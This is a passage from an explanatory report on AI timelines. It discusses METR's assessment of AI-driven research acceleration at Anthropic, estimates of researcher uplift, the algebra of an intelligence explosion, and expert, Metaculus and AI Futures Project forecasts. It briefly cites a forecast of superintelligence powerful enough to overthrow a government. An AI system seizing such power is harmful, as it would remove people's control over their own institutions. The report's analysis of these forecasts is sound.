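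Some of the evidence points the other way. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher in Epoch's November trial than GPT-6 Astra had in October, despite its higher ECI score. At the hardest level of *Slay the Spire*, the best model wins 20% of games and top human players win an estimated 85%. Every model so far may also have found the remaining freelance projects difficult, so the next 40 points could take longer than the last 40.

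The two interpretations differ most over abilities that these overall scores hardly measure. *TASTE* shows no improvement in how well models judge research. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game and showed little evidence of learning from experience. Both tests are small, and better models or training methods could change the results quickly. For now, there is a strong case that the gap is closing on work with a clear brief, but only a weak one that it is closing on judgement and learning on the job.

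Whether AI soon counts as AGI could therefore depend on whether the definition requires completing tasks or learning an unfamiliar job. Superintelligence would require both, as well as the ability to choose good problems.

A better trial would keep an AI system in one job for several months, let colleagues correct its work, and record whether it needed fewer corrections in the third month than in the first. The freelance projects and Epoch's tasks cannot show such improvement, because the system gets a new assignment each time and its result is marked only once.

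## Observation: how much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies use their current systems to help build the next ones. How much this speeds up their research is the most important evidence about the research-first route. That route could bring superintelligence close while people still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human workers, which is different from the pace of AI progress. If AI made researchers four times as productive, AI systems would probably improve less than four times as fast, because better systems also require computing power for experiments and training. A company can therefore have a large uplift but only a modest increase in how fast its AI systems improve.

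### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

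Outsiders usually learn about a model only when the company releases it, by which time employees may already be using it to build the next one. METR could date each Anthropic model, including those never released, from the day most employees got access to it. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

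METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

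The figure depends on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 being lower. The numbers for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which AI was already improving fastest.

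METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, is not the cause. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR also thinks other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Anthropic had earlier said that the gains it could identify behind Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability came from "human research, not AI assistance", according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

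Anthropic did not have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in October. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Any speedup from AI so far has come mainly from helping people.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are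 also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Outsiders can partly check that scores are rising faster, because many of the models are public and other groups test them. But the redactions prevent them from checking the conclusion that AI is the main cause. Outsiders also cannot check METR's finding, reported in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters more for superintelligence than the 1.9 figure does.

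METR's judgement deserves some weight because it had far better access than other outsiders and disclosed its possible conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR conceded that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations". The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed experts who were unsure.

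An earlier episode shows why the withheld details matter. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the confidential version, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly under two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

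Anthropic also had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. But a doubling plausibly due to AI would meet a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in the company's own safety policy. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

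### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

The abilities of a new model depend on training compute and on the quality of the methods for using it, and researchers improve only the methods. Suppose progress used to be 10 units a year, with 5 from more training compute and 5 from better methods. If progress doubles to 20 while training compute still contributes 5, better methods must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If methods had originally supplied two thirds of progress instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

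Researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments take computing power too. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its old trend, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. So a four- to ninefold uplift in labour would have been enough to double overall progress at the start.

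The last step accounts for easy ideas running out. A company that makes two years' progress in one also uses up two years' worth of the easiest discoveries, so it needs even more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates the current uplift at 10, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This speedup is much more useful than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

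These steps magnify any error in the starting figure. The table shows the results of the first two steps for different measurements of overall progress, if AI caused all of the acceleration and methods originally accounted for between half and two thirds of progress.

| Overall pace compared with before | Improvement in methods needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
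| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6.3 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

METR would not be surprised by any uplift between the top and bottom rows, or about 2 to 25. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, but points out that it fits informal polls of Anthropic staff, who put their own uplift at around 12. The polls are weak support, because METR gave them little weight. They were quick questions on Slack, the company's messaging system, and EconoTimes describes 12 as the top of the range of answers.

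### When acceleration sustains itself

Even a tenfold uplift would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion. According to the subtitle of Cotra's article, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only "if acceleration compounds". It will compound only if more capable AI adds research effort faster than further improvements become harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called this issue returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified it as the key to whether Good's intelligence explosion would happen.

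The condition takes only a little algebra. The pace of progress is research effort divided by difficulty:

pace = effort ÷ difficulty

Suppose each doubling of AI ability multiplies effort by *x* and difficulty by *y*. The pace of progress is then multiplied by *x* ÷ *y*. If *x* is greater than *y*, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, and the acceleration sustains itself. If *x* is smaller, progress slows unless something else adds to the effort. The table uses invented figures and starts with a doubling that takes 12 months.

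| Effort (*x*) | Difficulty (*y*) | Months taken by successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 … |
| 2 times | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 … |
| 2 times | 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 … |

The doublings in the top row get shorter so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many fit into three years. In practice, *x* and *y* would change long before then, but even a few doublings at the top row's pace could produce a system far beyond human experts. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI helps with research as much as it does in the middle row.

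According to the 1.9 figure, Anthropic's pace has risen, but we can't work out *x* or *y* from it. AI could double the pace once, when people first learn to use it well, and then add too little to offset the growing difficulty of research. One year of faster progress is about as consistent with that possibility as with the start of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic redacted the sort of evidence that would distinguish the two, particularly the details of bottlenecks and the estimates of how fast methods are improving.

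The need for computing power makes it harder for AI research to keep accelerating. Under Cotra's square-root formula, research effort grows only with the square root of labour. If research difficulty doubles each time AI ability doubles, AI has to make labour more than four times as productive with each doubling to sustain the acceleration.

But companies are also buying more computing power, which adds to research effort whether or not AI does. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that this computing power grows about threefold a year. He uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, which imply that this growth alone multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. Progress could therefore stay fast for several years without a self-sustaining loop, if companies could keep paying for the growth.

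### The case against an imminent explosion

Ramez Naam, the best-known recent sceptic, disputes the widespread belief among AI researchers and entrepreneurs that self-improving AI will soon take off (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's position as the view that an explosion is not imminent.

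One reason to think so is that Naam found a gap between benchmark results and workplace use, and his figures suggest it is widening. "Ability" in the growth condition means ability at real research. If benchmark scores rise much faster than usefulness at work, a doubling on a benchmark may add little to research effort, and *x* could be close to 1.

Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's internal models. This is good evidence that scores were rising faster, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about what the scores mean, because METR's headline figure also comes from benchmarks.

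A shortage of computing power is the most concrete bottleneck. Cotra's formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for some shortage of experiments, for example by designing better ones. But researchers who already have more ideas than they can test gain little from an AI system that supplies more. They would gain from one that could pick out the ideas worth testing, but that takes research judgement, which is what current models are worst at. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April that the speed-up from AI was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

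If computing power were a strict bottleneck, however, faster researchers could not have sped up progress at all. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the bottleneck has not been strict so far. Someone who believes strongly in the bottleneck should instead doubt METR's 80% figure.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks people conflate delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and setting off an intelligence explosion. Each can happen without the next. For instance, many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. They release products somewhat faster, but they still need human engineers, and it is unclear how much their users benefit.

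He expects research to go the same way. AI will do whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He also warns that researchers can become more productive while their field slows down. People notice their own productivity at once, but progress is often clear only in retrospect, so a company may optimise for productivity instead. If everyone uses similar AI models, their ideas could become more alike, which could make the problem worse.

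METR's assessment partly addresses his point, because METR measured how fast models improved and not just how many tasks AI had taken over. Anthropic seems to have reached the stage of faster progress he described, at least on benchmarks. His prediction that people will remain the bottleneck is still unsettled. It is consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions by itself, but it would be wrong if AI learned to do the work in between.

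### What eight times as much code implies

Another estimate of how much AI speeds up work is based on the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

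Kwa asked what the figure implies about research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do, such as thinking and planning experiments. If AI multiplies the code by eight and doesn't change the rest, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift varies only between 2.75 and 2.91 when he assumes that code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this formula does. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time from coding to other things. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to have made coding more than twenty times as fast, which would free a great deal of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time coding, and AI need only have made it about five times as fast. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up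 routine code much more than important code, he gets an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The main weakness of Kwa's estimate is that a line of code may be worth less than before. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the true increase is about 4.4-fold and uplift is around 2. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as an interactive chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. But AI may also help with work other than coding. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa says that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

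These figures are hard to reconcile with Cotra's uplift of 10. Under Kwa's formula, AI that helped only with code would have to multiply the amount of code by 100 to produce a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's output per person rose from 5.8 times the old level in the first quarter of 2026 to 8 times in the second. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 15 times by the end of the year. So either AI had begun to help enormously with thinking and planning by October, or uplift was well below 10. On the public evidence, the second seems more likely, because AI could do little alone in the most important parts of training.

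In Cotra's conversion table, an uplift of about 3 would correspond to an acceleration of 1.4, which is what METR found when it included all developers. Kwa's method also suggests that AI did little to start the acceleration. In the last quarter of 2025, code per person was only 2.5 times its old level, which implies an uplift of about 1.6. This agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025.

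### Developers' judgement of their own speed

These calculations are necessary because staff can't accurately judge how much AI speeds them up. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task the developers planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

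A follow-up that began in August 2025 had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time, while the new recruits were 4% faster. The confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

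METR does not trust these results, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and these were probably the tasks AI helped with most. One developer finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred others from joining. METR also found it hard to time people who worked on something else while an AI agent was running. It concludes that the true gain is probably larger than the trial suggests, but cannot say by how much.

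The first trial used the models of early 2025, so it is out of date as evidence that AI does not help programmers, though it is often cited that way. It still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them or slows them down. Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the error. Anthropic's staff do have experience with AI, but a quick poll in which some of them report an uplift of 12 still deserves little weight.

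A more careful survey found another source of exaggeration, which is that gains in speed overstate gains in value. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The typical answer was three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value, because people use AI for many tasks that it does quickly but that are not worth much. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

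Anthropic has used staff surveys as evidence of safety. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were crude. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### Measurements that would decide the matter

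Figures that companies already publish, such as revenue, are poor substitutes for a direct measurement. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grows, the combined growth rate rises even if neither company speeds up.

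The most useful figure would be the amount of training compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If it needed 1,000 units last year and needs 250 now, its methods have become four times as efficient, however much it spends. Publishing this figure regularly, along with staff numbers and the computing power used for experiments, would allow an almost direct test of the growth condition. AI's contribution would be growing faster than the added difficulty if efficiency improved faster with each new internal model while staff and experiments grew at their usual rates, but not if the rate of improvement jumped once and then returned to its earlier level.

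An experiment could establish how much of the gain is due to AI. A company could give each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a month before the other half, and have managers who did not know which teams had it judge the value of the results. This would avoid asking researchers to give up AI altogether, which some refused to do in METR's trial. It would measure only what the newest model adds, but that is what matters for whether acceleration compounds. Because research results vary so much, the comparison would need many teams or several rounds, and teams with early access could not share the new model's work with the others.

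Surveys could also become much more informative with little effort. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over individual employees. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls for Anthropic to publish the exact question it put to staff and how long they spent answering. It also calls for leading figures at the company to give precise estimates of how much AI speeds up their researchers.

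Outside evaluators should also run their own tests on unreleased models, using new tasks that include choosing between research ideas. If models improved twice as fast on benchmarks but no faster at choosing ideas, the results would favor Naam and Narayanan's view. If they improved twice as fast at both, a SAR would be much closer than it appears from current products.

Some of this would reveal the commercial secrets that Anthropic wanted to protect. A company could avoid this by showing the same unredacted evidence to a second group of evaluators, who would publish only their own estimates of AI's share of the acceleration and of the main bottlenecks. If they independently arrived at about 80% too, and found nothing likely to stop further acceleration, the public would have a much better reason to believe METR's conclusions.

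## Forecasts: what surveys, models and forecasters say about each date

In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Mowshowitz warns that people who quote such dates are often talking about different events. They may mean the day a company has a system with certain abilities, the day AI takes over AI research, or the day human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Comparing two forecasters' dates therefore may not show whether they agree, even if the dates are ten years apart or in the same year.

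Some forecasts don't specify an event. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, and the last prediction in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that it has no definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But nobody can grade "AGI 2027" without first choosing a threshold for AGI.

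### Older surveys of researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is one of the few surveys to separate AGI from superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom sent questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They avoided the term AGI and asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is close to the usual threshold for AGI. The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

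Respondents then assumed that such a machine existed and estimated how soon another would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30. If the length of this interval does not depend on when it starts, the two sets of answers imply at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070 (0.5 × 0.75). However, this threshold is lower than the one in Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains rather than most professions.

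The answers varied by group. People who had attended AGI conferences, 65% of whom replied, gave superintelligence a 90% chance within 30 years of human-level AI. The hundred most cited AI researchers, only 29% of whom replied, gave it 50%. The overall median therefore leans towards the views of the people keenest on the subject.

The wording of a question can matter even more. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, and the median was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey from 2022.

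An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that many respondents had no settled view and were reacting to the wording of the questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers and always showing how widely individual researchers disagree. That would be more honest than quoting 2047 alone, but averaging two inconsistent answers does not produce a well-considered forecast.

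Both questions were about machines that beat people at everything, including physical work, and cost less. That is more than AGI usually means but less than superintelligence, since a machine could meet both conditions by being slightly better than people.

### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026.

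It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is far above the level of a typical human. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

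The question is also about opinion, since it asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That could be years after AGI arrives, given how much experts already disagree about whether it has. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss how the institute once revised a report because it had misdescribed answers to this kind of question.

The published results give no date for superintelligence. The closest question is how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale of historic technologies. Experts gave an average of 35% to the level of electricity and 11% to the highest level, which the institute compares to the rise of humans. Someone could expect superintelligence by 2040 and still choose a lower level if they thought its effects would take time.

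### Two kinds of AGI on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and change them at any time, has separate questions about "weakly general" AI, general AI and superintelligence. In the second half of 2026, before METR's assessment, the medians were as follows:

| Question | Median | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
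| First general AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Time from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

The weak version requires one system to pass every test on a list. The Decoder mentions the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, read from a picture, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Today's models can do much harder things, but somebody has to run all the tests on a single system.

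The stronger version requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine. This is much stricter than the short tests that language models have passed. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also handle robotics and score highly on tests of general knowledge and programming. A system that could do the work of a research laboratory would still fail if it could not control a robot well enough.

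This helps to explain why adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median for general AI. If superintelligence had to meet the conditions for general AI, these dates would break the rule that superintelligence cannot be more likely than AGI by any date. But a superintelligence does not have to be good at robotics. Adding medians also gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

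Metaculus forecasts change a lot. The Decoder once reported that the date for weakly general AI had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. By December 2024, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026, and it has since slipped another nine months. For the stronger version, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 in October 2025, before it moved back to 2030. Because the forecast can move three years in eight months, it is only a record of current opinion, and its precision to the day is meaningless.

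### The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November

The earliest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues now all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

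METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They then estimate the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
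| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far its research tasks are automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra point on the ECI brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model and keep only the simulated futures that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Unlike the first four methods, the full model includes further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which is one reason its date is the earliest. That date becomes later when the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because many of those that reach 1.7 by November were growing faster than that. The group also uses a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement without more computing power. Much of the disagreement is about whether it can.

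The same model had not predicted this. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. The group concludes that the model was wrong and is still unsure why. But the measurement may be wrong too. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that rise, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2, no more than the group's figure for May.

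The dates have also moved in both directions before. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario showed the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by the time it came out. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates, and the large change came within the next three months.

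TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which takes slightly more skill than the expert panel's definition of AGI requires. Yet the group gives TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, while the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap arises because the panel answered before the summer's results in mathematics and before METR's assessment, and because its definition requires AGI to be on sale at a reasonable price. But the two groups clearly also disagree about what AI will be able to do.

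### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, follows the same evidence but expects slower progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted him and Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In his introduction, Patel says that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. In the conversation, Erdil puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years. Patel also reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

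They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI improves rapidly while the supply of computing power and most of the data stay fixed. Better AI might use those resources so much more efficiently that it soon produces even better AI, and this might repeat until efficiency had improved by many orders of magnitude. Ten years of progress could then fit into about six months. Erdil accepts that this is possible, but thinks the evidence is too weak to call it likely.

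Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, though he says it could take until 2028 or 2029. He expects progress to speed up greatly after that and soon remove weaknesses such as current systems' need for far more data than people to learn something new. In his view, a company can therefore automate research first and solve learning on the job afterwards. Someone who thinks a SAR must already learn well from few examples will expect automating research to be harder than he does.

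The disagreement is smaller than it may seem. Erdil's probability of 20% means odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it is not would raise him to even odds, or 50%. Both men agree that even 20% calls for a plan.

Erdil expects AI to keep advancing. His forecast for 2027 includes AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and robots that can do simple tasks such as folding laundry at about human speed. These advances would remove weaknesses that people now cite against AGI, but they would not show that superintelligence was close. A forecaster can expect AI to become much more general next year and still think an intelligence explosion unlikely.

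Other well-known forecasters fall between the two or close to Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Patel, a podcaster, now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Patel's threshold resembles TED-AI. Christiano's is about power, so an AI system could in principle reach it while remaining worse than people at many things.

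### Sceptics who give no date

Smith increasingly doubts that the timing of an intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. Besides Naam's objections, he summarises an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

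Rising costs count more against an explosion on a fixed supply of computing power than against fast progress while companies keep spending more.

Narayanan expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as earlier technologies did. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says this holds unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He also argues that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is more about the effects of superintelligence than about when it will exist, and it could be true even if Kokotajlo's dates are right.

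Williams sympathises with the sceptics. He accepts as a starting point their argument that extraordinary events rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and he thinks even the strongest ones show only that progress towards superintelligence will be slower, or superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, than its proponents expect.

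The argument from rarity counts heavily against a prediction that the whole world will change within two years, but much less against a prediction that AI will do a particular kind of research well, because AI has recently learned to do several kinds of difficult work.

None of these sceptics gives a probability for any date, so nobody will be able to measure how accurate they were, whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2028. Erdil's 20% is more useful in this respect.

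### How earlier forecasts turned out

The most famous failed forecasts were too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is roughly AGI. In the same year Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, or superintelligence, before the end of the century. Neither forecast came true. Smith recalls that the novelist Vernor Vinge put the "Singularity", his term for what follows an intelligence explosion, somewhere between 2005 and 2030, a range that still has a few years left.

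Recent forecasts have more often put milestones too late. Müller and Bostrom mention a poll of 21 attendees at a 2009 AGI conference, who presumably took the idea of AGI more seriously than most people. The attendees gave a machine a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040, but GPT-4.5 passed a standard five-minute version in 2025.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared many forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were usually too optimistic. Todd suggests that it would have been quite accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six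 to 18 months.

The table below includes some of his examples and others from the expert panel and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in December 2024: AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd in August 2025: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
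| Expert panel in spring 2026: longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*: score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

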